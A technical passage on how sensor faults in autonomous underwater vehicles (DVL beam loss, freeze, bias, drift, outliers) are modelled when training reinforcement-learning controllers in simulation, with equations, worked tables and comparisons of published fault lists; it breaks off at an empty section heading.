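# Sensor faults in autonomous navigation and how they are modelled when training learned controllers

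## How vehicles measure their motion and how controllers are trained on simulated readings

A sensor fault is an error in a sensor's reading that the sensor's normal noise does not explain. Autonomous vehicles steer by their sensors, so a fault can affect the motors with no person in between to notice it. In a growing number of vehicles, the controller that turns readings into motor commands is a neural network, which engineers train by trial and error in a simulator and then copy onto the vehicle. The simulator has to generate sensor readings as well as simulate physics, and it usually adds only one simple kind of error to those readings.

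Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which map the seabed, inspect pipelines and monitor the ocean without a pilot, are especially exposed to this problem because satellite positioning does not work below the surface. Even in fresh water, a GPS signal falls to about a third of its power within about three centimetres, and salt makes the absorption stronger. A submerged vehicle therefore has to surface for a satellite fix. *POSYDON*, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, aimed to remove that need by letting vehicles measure their distance to a few long-range sound sources. Kinsey, Eustice and Whitcomb (2006) note in *A Survey of Underwater Vehicle Navigation* that onboard instruments measure depth, heading, pitch and roll directly, but none does the same for horizontal position, so the vehicle has to work it out from other measurements.

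Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, trained a controller for an AUV of about 26 kg with six thrusters. The vehicle's inertial measurement unit and Doppler velocity log measure its motion. Software called a state estimator combines their readings into one estimate of position, velocity and orientation. A neural network takes that estimate and the goal, and outputs a command for each thruster.

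### What the sensors measure

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, normally three of each at right angles. The gyroscopes measure rotation rate. The accelerometers measure specific force, which is acceleration with the effect of gravity included, so an accelerometer lying still on a table reads 9.8 m/s² upwards. A computer adds up the rotation rates over time to get the vehicle's orientation, uses the orientation to remove the effect of gravity, adds up the remaining acceleration to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position. An IMU with a computer that does this is an inertial navigation system. It needs no signals from outside the vehicle, but every small error in the readings carries over into all later estimates.

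A Doppler velocity log (DVL) is a sonar that points at the seabed. It sends out four slanted beams of sound and measures how far the frequency of each echo has shifted. For a beam of frequency f, the shift is about 2fv/c, where v is the vehicle's speed along the beam and c is the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 m/s. At 300 kHz, a speed of 1 m/s along the beam shifts the echo by 400 Hz. Each beam measures velocity in only one direction, so the DVL needs echoes from at least three beams to find the velocity in three dimensions. This condition, called bottom lock, can fail, for instance over a trench or when the vehicle is too far above the seabed.

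A depth sensor measures water pressure and converts it to depth with standard equations for seawater. It is the least troublesome of the group. By the accuracies that Kinsey and colleagues give, a temperature-calibrated sensor rated for 3,000 m would be accurate to about 3 m with a strain gauge and about 0.3 m with a quartz crystal.

Underwater, acoustic positioning takes the place of GPS. In a long-baseline system, the vehicle measures the travel time of sound to several beacons at surveyed positions, multiplies each time by the speed of sound, and finds the one position that fits all the distances. An ultra-short-baseline system needs only a small array of receivers, usually under a ship's hull, which measures the distance and direction to the vehicle. Neither method accumulates error over a mission, but both depend on equipment outside the vehicle and on an accurate value for the speed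 of sound, which varies with temperature, salinity and depth (Acoustics Today, 2020). Both are also slow, because a signal takes nearly seven seconds to reach a beacon 5 km away and return, and the vehicle moves during that time.

The table gives the typical figures that Kinsey and colleagues collected.

| Sensor | What it measures | Readings per second | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMU | Specific force and rotation rate | 1–1,000 | No limit |
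| DVL | Velocity over the seabed | 1–5 | Within 18–100 m of the seabed, depending on the model |
| Pressure sensor | Depth | About 1 | Full ocean depth |
| Long baseline, 12 kHz | Position, to 0.1–10 m | 0.1–1, at times one fix in 20 seconds or more | 5–10 km |
| Long baseline, 300 kHz | Position, to under 1 cm | 1–10 | 100 m |

These numbers are twenty years old, but inertial sensors still deliver readings far more often than Doppler velocity logs (DVLs). *Seamless Underwater Navigation with Limited Doppler Velocity Log Measurements* (Cohen and Klein, 2024) uses recordings from Snapir, an autonomous underwater vehicle whose inertial system delivers 100 readings a second and whose DVL delivers one.

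### Dead reckoning and the state estimator

Dead reckoning is the computation of position by adding up measured motion from a known start. With a velocity vₖ at step k and a time Δt between steps, the rule is

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ Δt.

The DVL measures velocity relative to the vehicle's own axes, so the computer must first use the measured heading to convert it into north and east components. A one-degree heading error adds 17 m of sideways position error per kilometre travelled. The rule never removes an error from p. Even so, the method can work well with good instruments. Kinsey and colleagues cite a Doppler system whose error was 0.4% of the distance travelled on five-hour runs at five knots, or about 185 m after 46 km.

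An IMU gives frequent readings, but the velocity computed from them drifts. A DVL gives less frequent velocity readings that do not drift in this way, so a state estimator combines the two. The estimator is usually a Kalman filter or, because the equations of motion are nonlinear, an extended Kalman filter, which approximates them as linear at each step. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (Damari, Yampolsky et al., 2026) describes the combination of inertial system and DVL as the prevailing arrangement for AUVs.

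The filter works in a cycle of predicting, comparing and correcting. For forward speed alone, in simplified form, the cycle is

- predict: v⁻ = v + a Δt
- compare: r = z − v⁻
- correct: v⁺ = v⁻ + K r, with K = P / (P + R)

Here a is the acceleration from the IMU and z is the reading from the DVL. The innovation r is the difference between the reading and its predicted value. P is the variance of the prediction's error, which the filter computes as it runs, and R is the variance of the DVL's noise, which an engineer normally sets beforehand. The Kalman gain K, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to its prediction.

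Suppose the filter predicts a speed of 1.00 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s, and the DVL measures 1.06 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The innovation is 0.06 m/s, K is 0.69, and the corrected speed is 1.04 m/s. On Snapir, the filter predicts about a hundred times for each correction. If a DVL reading is missing, the filter keeps predicting and P grows.

Real filters track more than speed, and Cohen and Klein's tracks twelve quantities: three components each of the velocity error, the orientation error, the remaining accelerometer bias (a constant offset) and the remaining gyroscope bias. It can therefore estimate an offset in the inertial measurement unit (IMU) and subtract it, but it has no corresponding variable for an offset in the Doppler velocity log (DVL), whose readings it treats as correct on average.

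### Training a controller in simulation

The controller at the end of this chain may be a formula that an engineer has tuned by hand or a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to commands. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a policy. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and outputs a command, called an action. The simulator then computes how the vehicle moves, and a formula computes a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping condition. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

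In the work of Roche and colleagues the observation consists of the vehicle's orientation and the one it should reach, its linear and rotational velocity, and its offset from the goal. The action is a set of six thruster commands. In their tank experiments the reward at each step was

r = λₚ exp(−‖p‖²) + λ_q exp(−‖q‖²) + λᵥ exp(−‖v‖²) + λₐ exp(−‖a‖²),

where p is the position error, q the orientation error, v the velocity and a the thruster command. Each term is largest when its quantity is zero, and the weights λ settle what matters most. The choice of weights has visible effects. With a cautious set that rewarded low speed, the vehicle often got to the right place slowly and then failed to turn to the right heading.

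Roche and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated copies of the vehicle at once. Each copy started in a random pose within 5 m of its goal and had 10 seconds, or 500 steps of 0.02 seconds, to reach it. The training algorithm maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99ᵏ, so a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of its value. They then loaded the network onto the vehicle and ran it without further training, first in a tank and then in a bay in the US Virgin Islands.

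The simulated vehicle never matches the real one exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on details that hold only in the simulator. The common remedy is domain randomization, varying the simulator's physics and sensor errors at random during training so that the policy tolerates such differences. In *AquaOrbit*, Yao, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained an underwater robot to circle a target, and in each episode they multiplied its drag and its added mass (the inertia of the water it pushes along) by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. *EasyUUV* (2025) compares underwater policies trained with no, small and large variation by testing them on simulated vehicles with densities 5% below or above the default. It reports that broader variation improved robustness.

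A test by Roche and colleagues shows a limit of randomization. They fixed an extra 0.9 kg to the stern and trained three policies, each with a different model of water drag and enough variation in volume and balance to cover the added weight. The policy trained with the most detailed drag model completed the course in all five trials. The other two did not reach a single waypoint, although one of them had scored well in simulation. Varying volume and balance did not make up for a drag model of the wrong form. Roche and colleagues did not randomize sensor error, but a simulator that varies only the size of sensor noise, and not its character, may have the same problem.

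A policy also has to act under partial observability, meaning that the observation at one moment does not determine the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings. Yao and colleagues left linear velocity out of the observation because their robot could estimate it under water only by adding up IMU acceleration, and the estimate drifted too much to be reliable. They gave the policy the target's recent displacements instead, since a short history can provide information missing from a single reading.

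On the vehicle of Roche and colleagues, a DVL fault passes through the Kalman filter before it reaches the policy, and the filter may weaken it or spread it into other quantities. By contrast, the policy of Yao and colleagues receives the camera's measurement of the target's position without a filter that fuses it with the other sensors' readings.

### White noise, the usual assumption

Most simulators that model sensor error at all start from the true value and add a random number:

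yₜ = xₜ + nₜ.

Here xₜ is the true value at time step t, yₜ is the reading that the policy receives, and nₜ is white noise, a random error with a mean of zero that is independent of the errors at all other steps. It is usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ.

*Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026), a study of surface vessels, adds Gaussian noise to everything the policy observes except its own past actions. For positions, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. Yao and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the IMU's rotation rates, but they model their camera more realistically, with delays and periods when it loses the target. Tests of state estimators often assume Gaussian noise too. For example, *Compressed delayed-information projection for underwater navigation under acoustic measurement latency* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of 0.05 m/s to simulated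 DVL readings.

There are good reasons to model sensor error as white noise. It takes only one number per sensor to specify, and the manufacturer's data sheet often gives that number. The simulator doesn't have to store earlier errors, which helps when it runs thousands of vehicles in parallel. The basic Kalman filter also assumes white noise. Most importantly, white noise averages out. The mean of N readings of an unchanging quantity has an error of σ/√N, so averaging a hundred readings with 2.5 cm of noise reduces the error to 2.5 mm. A policy trained on such readings can do well by smoothing them or by reacting gently to each one.

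Navigation engineers use more detailed sensor models than y = x + n, in which a reading is the true value plus noise. Cohen and Klein model a DVL reading as the true velocity with a scale error, plus a bias and white noise. In their tests, they set the bias to 0.01 m/s and the noise to 0.042 m/s. Although the bias is about a quarter the size of the noise, it causes a larger position error over time. In an hour of dead reckoning with one reading a second, a constant forward-speed error of 0.01 m/s adds up to 36 m, while the noise typically contributes about 2.5 m because it largely cancels out. A policy trained with only the noise has had no opportunity to learn about the bias. Real sensors can also stop reporting, repeat an old value, drift, or jump to a wildly wrong value, which raises the question of how a controller trained on y = x + n behaves when it encounters errors other than noise.

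## The kinds of sensor fault and their equations

To put an error other than white noise into a simulator, an engineer needs a formula for it. Recorded examples can't fill the need alone. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, note that few recorded instances of sensor faults exist and that causing a particular fault on purpose is just as hard. The common faults all fit into one extension of y = x + n:

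yₜ = mₜ (g xₜ₋ₖ + bₜ + oₜ + nₜ) + (1 − mₜ) hₜ.

The symbols mean the following:

- xₜ₋ₖ is the true value k steps ago, so k is the delay
- g is the gain, which multiplies the true value
- bₜ is an error that stays constant or changes slowly
- oₜ is a large error that is zero at almost every step
- nₜ is white noise, as before
- mₜ is 1 if a fresh reading arrives at step t and 0 if none does
- hₜ is whatever takes the reading's place when none arrives

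For a healthy sensor, g = 1, k = 0, b = 0, o = 0 and m = 1, which leaves y = x + n. Each fault changes one of these terms for L steps, starting at step s. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. In this notation, a permanent fault has no end, a transient fault has a short L, and an intermittent fault stops and starts again.

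### Signal loss and freeze

During signal loss, mₜ = 0 and the policy receives only hₜ, which the sensor does not influence. The receiving software may leave this value empty, insert a default such as zero, or repeat the last reading.

The simulator also needs a rule for when readings go missing. The simplest drops each reading independently with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, a gap lasts 1.1 steps on average. Another rule has one probability for starting a gap and a second for continuing it. With values of 0.011 and 0.9, the sensor still loses about a tenth of its readings, but the average gap lasts ten steps. The loss rate alone therefore describes this fault poorly, since the same rate can mean many brief gaps or a few long ones. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses bursts of missing readings like these to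 train models that forecast wind-turbine power, air quality and similar quantities.

In a freeze, the sensor keeps sending the last value from before the onset:

yₜ = yₛ₋₁ for s ≤ t < s + L.

Apart from the noise in the frozen reading, the error is xₛ₋₁ − xₜ, the change in the true value since the onset. A frozen speed reading is almost correct while the vehicle cruises at constant speed, and becomes wrong only when the vehicle speeds up or slows down. For smart-home sensors, *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) defines the repeated value as any constant, inside or outside the sensor's normal range.

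### Bias and drift

A bias is a constant, bₜ = β, and its only parameter besides onset and duration is its size. For drift, one rule covers the usual models:

bₜ = φ bₜ₋₁ + r + wₜ,

where φ is the fraction of the previous error that remains, r is a fixed change per step, and wₜ is a fresh random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ_w. The error starts from zero just before the onset.

Linear drift has φ = 1 and no random part, so the error after j steps is r·j. If r is 0.03 m/s per step, the error reaches 0.30 m/s after ten steps.

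Random-walk drift has φ = 1 and r = 0. Each step adds a random amount to the error, and nothing returns the error toward zero. After j steps the error's standard deviation is σ_w√j, so with σ_w = 0.04 m/s it reaches 0.4 m/s after a hundred steps and keeps growing.

First-order Gauss-Markov drift has r = 0 and φ between 0 and 1, so part of the old error fades at every step. Its standard deviation levels off at σ_w/√(1 − φ²), which is 0.067 m/s for φ = 0.8 and the same σ_w. The correlation between two errors j steps apart is φʲ, so with φ = 0.8 it falls to about a half after three steps. Engineers usually specify a correlation time T instead of φ and convert it with φ = exp(−Δt/T).

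Setting φ to 0 turns the rule into white noise, so a simulator can move from independent errors to a random walk by changing only φ. The parameters depend on the length of the time step. A simulator that runs at 50 steps a second instead of one must divide r by 50 and, for a random walk, σ_w by √50 (about 7), or the simulated sensor will drift far too fast.

Whether an error counts as bias or drift also depends on the length of the observation. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates faults in accelerometers on structures, notes that a bias can result from drift during earlier recordings. A gyroscope error that changes over an hour is drift on a survey mission but practically a bias in a ten-second training episode.

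### Outliers and other distortions

At each step, an outlier model sets oₜ to zero with probability 1 − p and to a large random number with probability p. At p = 0.01, a DVL with one reading per second produces an outlier every 100 seconds on average.

Alternatively, the simulator can draw nₜ from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. A Gaussian error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million readings, whereas an error from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds five times its scale about once in 65. Unlike the two-part version, which produces either normal noise or a wild value, the heavy-tailed version also produces many errors of intermediate size. Both versions draw each error independently, so neither imitates a sensor that gives several wild readings in a row.

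Four more distortions need only a line each:

- saturation: the sensor reports its upper or lower limit whenever the true value lies beyond it
- scale error: g differs from 1, so the error grows with the true value and vanishes at zero
- delay: k is greater than 0, so the reading is correct but old
- reduced rate: mₜ = 1 only at every Nth step

### One signal under each fault

In the table, a vehicle's true forward speed rises by 0.05 m/s per step. Each fault begins at step 4 and ends after step 8, except that the outlier lasts for one step and the white noise runs throughout. The fault rows leave out the noise. Both random drifts use the same draws of wₜ: 0.04, 0.03, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.02.

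| Reading, m/s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| White noise, σ = 0.04 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Signal loss, left empty | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | – | – | – | – | – | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Signal loss, zero inserted | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
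| Freeze | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Bias of 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Linear drift, 0.03 per step | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Random-walk drift | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Gauss-Markov drift, φ = 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
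| Outlier of 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 3.25 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Saturation at 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Scale error, g = 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Delay of 2 steps | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Reduced rate, every 3rd step | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.45 |

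From step 4 to step 8, the average error is 0.01 m/s for the white noise and 0.10 m/s for the bias. The error from the freeze starts at 0.05 m/s and ends at 0.25 m/s.

Some rows would be hard to tell apart without knowing the true speed. During steady acceleration, a delay of two steps produces the same readings as a bias of −0.10 m/s. When the acceleration stops, the delayed reading catches up with the true speed but the biased one stays wrong. From step 5, saturation looks like a freeze. Over five steps the random walk resembles the linear drift, although it could reverse direction over a longer run.

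The errors have different statistical effects. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) compares the readings of an industrial flow meter with a forecast. When the sensor loses precision, the differences spread out but their mean stays at zero. A bias shifts the mean suddenly. Drift shifts the mean so slowly that an operator can mistake the fault for a real change in the flow.

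### Published lists of faults

*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) sorts faults by the shape of the signal, much as the equations do, into nine types: bias, stuck, drift, erratic, crosstalk, hysteresis, saturation, spike and hard-over. Crosstalk is a response to something the sensor should not measure. Hysteresis makes a reading depend on past as well as present input, so a rising and a falling signal can give different readings at the same true value. A hard-over fault drives the output past its maximum threshold. The list omits signal loss, delay and reduced rate, perhaps because the review treats the sensor as a device that always produces an output.

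*A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 publications on road vehicles and groups failures by sensor and cause. Satellite receivers, for example, suffer from clock errors, reflected signals, jamming and spoofing. The table of failures has a single entry for the IMU, error accumulation and drift. The only acoustic sensor in the survey is the ultrasonic parking sensor, which has a range of about 2 m.

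Matos and colleagues also distinguish failures from limitations. An ultrasonic sensor that misses an object 100 m away has reached a limitation, because the object is beyond its specified range. By the same reasoning, so has a DVL that loses bottom lock because the seabed is out of range. The controller gets the same gap in the readings as it would from a broken instrument, so the distinction matters little for training.

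*Potential sources of sensor data anomalies for autonomous vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also classifies by cause, and counts cyberattacks among its four sources. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides the faults of cameras, radar and laser scanners into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Such lists help a safety engineer decide what to inspect or redesign, but they don't provide numbers for a simulator, because one cause can produce several signal shapes and several causes can produce the same shape. When Possenti and colleagues turned their categories into software, they wrote 94 routines that each imitate a symptom in the data.

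Possenti and colleagues also give the definitions from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles' electronics. The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error as a discrepancy between a measured and a correct value, and a failure as the end of the intended behaviour. A worn part would be a fault, and the resulting bₜ would be an error. Researchers working on robots and controllers commonly call both faults, as Possenti and colleagues do.

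PX4, an open-source autopilot used mainly on drones, has a practical list, because its developers need to cause faults in tests. PX4's *System Failure Injection* defines seven types:

- off: the sensor stops publishing
- stuck: it constantly reports the same value
- garbage: it publishes random noise
- wrong: it publishes invalid values that still look reasonable
- slow: it publishes at a reduced rate
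- delayed: it publishes valid data late
- intermittent: it publishes on and off

The next table matches these lists with the terms of the measurement equation. It leaves out the lists that group faults by cause, which do not map onto the equation.

| Fault | Jombo and colleagues | PX4, seven types | Borhani and colleagues | Windmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal loss | – | Off, intermittent | Fail-stop | MissingData, PacketLoss |
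| Freeze | Stuck | Stuck | Stuck-at | StuckSensor |
| Bias | Bias | Wrong | – | Drift |
| Drift | Drift | – | Drift | LinearDrift, NonlinearDrift |
| Outlier | Spike | – | Outlier, spike | Spike |
| Excess noise | Erratic | Garbage | High-noise | Noise |
| Saturation | Saturation | – | – | TrimmingConstant |
| Scale error | – | – | – | Attenuation, Scaling |
| Delay or changed rate | – | Delayed, slow | – | TimeStretch, TimeCompress |

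All four lists include freezes and excess noise, and their descriptions of a freeze match. The meaning of "drift" varies. Jombo and colleagues and Borhani and colleagues use it for an error that grows over time, but Windmann and colleagues use it in their tests for a constant offset. The "mean drift" in *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015), a study of vibration sensors on a bridge, is also a bias, because it changes the mean but not the dynamics. A controller may therefore pass a test labelled "drift" without ever having been exposed to an error that changes over time.

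"Spike" also has more than one meaning. Jombo and colleagues describe spikes at regular intervals, whereas the bridge study assumes that they are rare and occur at random times. Borhani and colleagues use "spike" for a run of sharply changing readings and "outlier" for a single wild one. A detector that looks for regular spikes would miss random ones, and a filter that discards one bad reading could let through most of a run.

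PX4's "wrong" fault is defined even more vaguely. PX4 passes failure commands in MAVLink, a message format for drones, and Docs.rs' *Enum mavlink::avssuas::FailureType* defines the type only as a unit that is consistently wrong, which could mean a bias, a scale error or a drift. The development version of PX4's documentation, *Інжекція помилки системи* (a Ukrainian edition mostly in English), is more specific, but the meaning varies by sensor. For a gyroscope or accelerometer, "wrong" adds a constant bias. For a satellite receiver, it changes the reported fix type and jamming state but not the position. For a motor controller's telemetry, it divides the voltage by ten and multiplies the rotation speed by ten.

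The seven types do not include drift, isolated outliers, saturation or scale error. The development version adds drift that grows at a constant rate, but only for gyroscopes and accelerometers, and it does not model drift as a random walk or Gauss-Markov process. It also has no DVL or acoustic positioning component.

According to the PX4 development documentation, no sensor simulator or driver currently applies the listed faults "slow", "delayed" or "intermittent". PX4 rejects a command for a fault that neither it nor any simulator implements, but it accepts a command for a fault that works only in a simulator or environment other than the one in use. For example, it accepts a command to freeze the airspeed sensor of a real aircraft, although that fault takes effect only in simulation. A researcher who relies on the acknowledgement could therefore record a successful test of a fault that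 never occurred.

### Announced and silent faults

Borhani and colleagues distinguish fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that leave it running with incorrect data. For a controller, it is more useful to distinguish faults by whether they come with a sign that software can check without knowing the true value. An announced fault has such a sign, either a missing message or a validity flag set to "invalid", as a DVL can send when it loses bottom lock. A silent fault produces readings that arrive on time, carry a "valid" flag and have believable values. Freeze, bias and drift are usually silent.

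PX4's motor failures show the difference, although they aren't sensor faults. With "off", PX4 stops the motor and reports it as failed, so the software that divides thrust among the motors can compensate. With "wrong", PX4 stops the motor in the same way but doesn't report the failure, so the software keeps sending it commands.

Some faults fit neither category clearly. An outlier carries no flag, but a range check catches a speed of 50 m/s on a vehicle that can only reach 2 m/s. A delay is visible if the sensor timestamps each reading when it takes the measurement, but hidden if the computer adds the timestamp on arrival. Timestamps can also hide a freeze. When PX4 injects a "stuck" fault into camera-based position estimates in simulation, it repeats the last good sample with fresh timestamps, so a check for old data would not detect the fault.

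### How signal loss becomes a freeze

Signal loss starts out as an announced fault, but ordinary software often makes it silent. A neural network takes a fixed number of inputs at every step and cannot accept an empty one, so the program must supply a number. In a typical control program, one routine writes each new reading into a variable and another routine reads that variable whenever the policy needs an observation. If no message arrives, the variable still contains the old value. The policy then receives

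hₜ = yₜ₋₁,

and after several missing steps every observation equals yₛ₋₁, exactly as in a freeze. Nobody has to choose this "hold-last" convention, since it follows from the way the program stores readings.

Windmann and colleagues model stuck sensors and missing data with the same formula, which holds the last value, a strategy they call common and simple in live systems. In their tests, a stuck fault affects up to half of the continuous sensors at separate times and can last for nearly the whole input window, while missing data affects all sensors at once and lasts for up to about half of the window.

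Hold-last also occurs when the sensor is working. If a policy ran at 50 steps a second, like that of Roche and colleagues, and read a one-per-second DVL directly, it would receive every healthy reading 50 times. A repeated value would suggest a fault only after more than a second. A policy trained in a simulator that delivers a fresh DVL reading at every step would never have encountered this normal repetition.

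Inserting zero makes the gap more visible but creates another ambiguity, because zero is often a legitimate reading. A speed of zero means the vehicle has stopped, and a depth of zero means it is at the surface. The effect also depends on whether the program inserts the zero before or after normalizing the network's inputs, which engineers commonly do by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the mean speed in training was 1.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. A zero inserted before normalization becomes −6, far outside the usual range. A zero inserted afterwards gives the network the same input as a reading of 1.2 m/s.

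Some devices send a special code in place of a missing value, which can turn signal loss into an outlier. Windmann and colleagues give the example of an out-of-range reading that one program stores as a code and another decodes as an extreme number. If a driver used −32,768 to mean "no velocity" and the receiving program read it as millimetres per second, the policy would receive a velocity of −32.8 m/s.

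If a state estimator processes the sensor's readings before they reach the policy, it can replace missing readings with its own predictions. The policy then receives a smooth, changing speed, but it cannot tell from that number alone that the DVL has stopped contributing. The program can indicate this by giving the policy mₜ, or the time since the last fresh reading, as an extra input. This helps only when the program detects that a reading is missing. If the sensor has frozen but keeps sending messages on schedule, mₜ stays at 1 unless a separate fault detector catches the problem.

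## Field records of acoustic sensor faults

A simulator that uses these equations needs values for how often a sensor loses its signal, how long each loss lasts and how large the errors are. Engineers have described the causes of acoustic sensor faults in detail but have published few of these values.

### From four beams to one velocity

The four beams of a Doppler velocity log (DVL) usually point to the front right, rear right, rear left and front left of the vehicle, and each tilts away from straight down by the same angle θ. In this arrangement, which Cohen and Klein describe, beam i measures the speed

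yᵢ = vₓ cos ψᵢ sin θ + v_y sin ψᵢ sin θ + v_z cos θ.

Here vₓ, v_y and v_z are the vehicle's forward, rightward and downward velocities, and ψᵢ is the beam's direction measured clockwise from the bow, which is 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°. With θ = 30°, a vehicle moving straight ahead at 1.5 m/s gives readings of 0.53 m/s on the two front beams and −0.53 m/s on the two rear ones.

The velocity has three unknown components, so three beams are enough to find it. With all four, the software uses least squares to find the velocity that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the measured beam speeds and the speeds that velocity would produce. The fourth beam also allows a check. Without errors, y₁ + y₃ equals y₂ + y₄ at any velocity, so an error of 1 m/s on one beam makes the two sums differ by 1 m/s. If the software ignored this difference, its forward and sideways velocities would each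 be wrong by 0.71 m/s.

The check cannot detect an error that multiplies all four readings by the same factor, because the sums remain equal. It also cannot detect an identical offset on all four beams, which affects only the vertical velocity. *DVL-DeepONet* (2026) adds such an offset of 0.001 m/s to recorded beam speeds from the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) Snapir to imitate a DVL bias. Given this geometry, the offset does not change the horizontal velocity, but a separate scale error of 0.7% does.

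If one beam fails to return, the DVL can still compute a velocity, but it can no longer check the beams for consistency, and the noise in every direction grows by about 40%. If two fail, more than one velocity fits the remaining readings. For example, readings of 0.53 m/s from the two front beams would fit a vehicle moving ahead at 1.5 m/s or one sinking at 0.61 m/s with no forward motion. A state estimator that accepts only complete velocities then receives nothing from the DVL. Cohen and Klein also describe a "tightly coupled" estimator, which takes in each beam separately and so gains some information from even one or two. Other algorithms estimate the missing beams.

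### Why beams fail to return

Broken instruments seem to cause few of the losses of Doppler velocity log (DVL) readings. Topini, Fanelli and colleagues (2023) describe DVL hardware failures as rare and attribute wrong or missing velocities to regular operating conditions. Their paper, *An experimental comparison of Deep Learning strategies for AUV navigation*, used recordings that two AUVs from Britain's National Oceanography Centre made in Loch Ness in November 2021.

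Altitude is the simplest cause. The maximum range depends on the instrument, the surroundings and the vehicle's speed, and Topini and colleagues put it at up to 200 m. A vehicle that sinks at 1 m/s towards a seabed 3,000 m down would spend at least 47 minutes out of range. Some DVLs can measure velocity relative to the water instead, but this requires enough suspended particles to return an echo, and some waters are too clear. This velocity also excludes the movement of the water.

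The vehicle's attitude changes the length of the beams. When a level vehicle is 100 m above a flat seabed, beams at 30° each travel 115 m to reach the bottom. If the vehicle pitches by 30°, as it might during a dive, the distance along two of the beams grows to about 175 m. Those beams also strike the seabed at a shallower angle, so less sound returns. Because pitching weakens two beams together, it can leave the DVL with only two of its four beams, fewer than it needs. A steep slope has a similar effect on a level vehicle, and soft mud weakens the echo on all four beams.

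Cohen and Klein add trenches and rocks that deflect the beams, and animals that block them. Topini and colleagues mention bubbles, and *NAViLoss* (2026) lists acoustic interference. *DIVO* (2026) notes that three beams may not be available in deep water or over an unstructured seabed. The resulting losses would vary widely in length. A passing fish may block a beam for a second, whereas a 30 m trench would affect a vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s for about 20 seconds. A simulator that drops single readings at random would reproduce only the shortest of these losses.

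Recordings confirm that signal losses happen but give little information about how often. *SOLAQUA* (Ohrem, Haugaløkken and Kelasidi, 2025) presents data recorded by an underwater robot at a Norwegian fish farm in August 2024, including 54 automatic runs along a net. The robot's DVL pointed forwards to measure speed relative to the net. The researchers tried two makes of DVL, and both produced invalid readings. For their plots, they replaced each invalid reading with the last valid one, the same hold-last convention that makes a signal loss appear as a frozen reading. The data are public, so other researchers could count the invalid readings.

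*MissBeamNet* (2023) uses a larger set of DVL readings from Snapir in the Mediterranean, but all invalid readings were removed before training. The remaining 39,861 readings, at one per second, fill the stated 663 minutes of recording, so the stated time seems to exclude the gaps. *Estimating DVL Velocity in Complete Beam Measurement Outage Scenarios* (Klein, Gutnik and Lipman, 2022) describes another 90 minutes of data, collected with two types of AUV to test a method for bridging complete outages. There appears to be no public figure for the rate of DVL loss measured across many missions.

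### Wild and biased velocities

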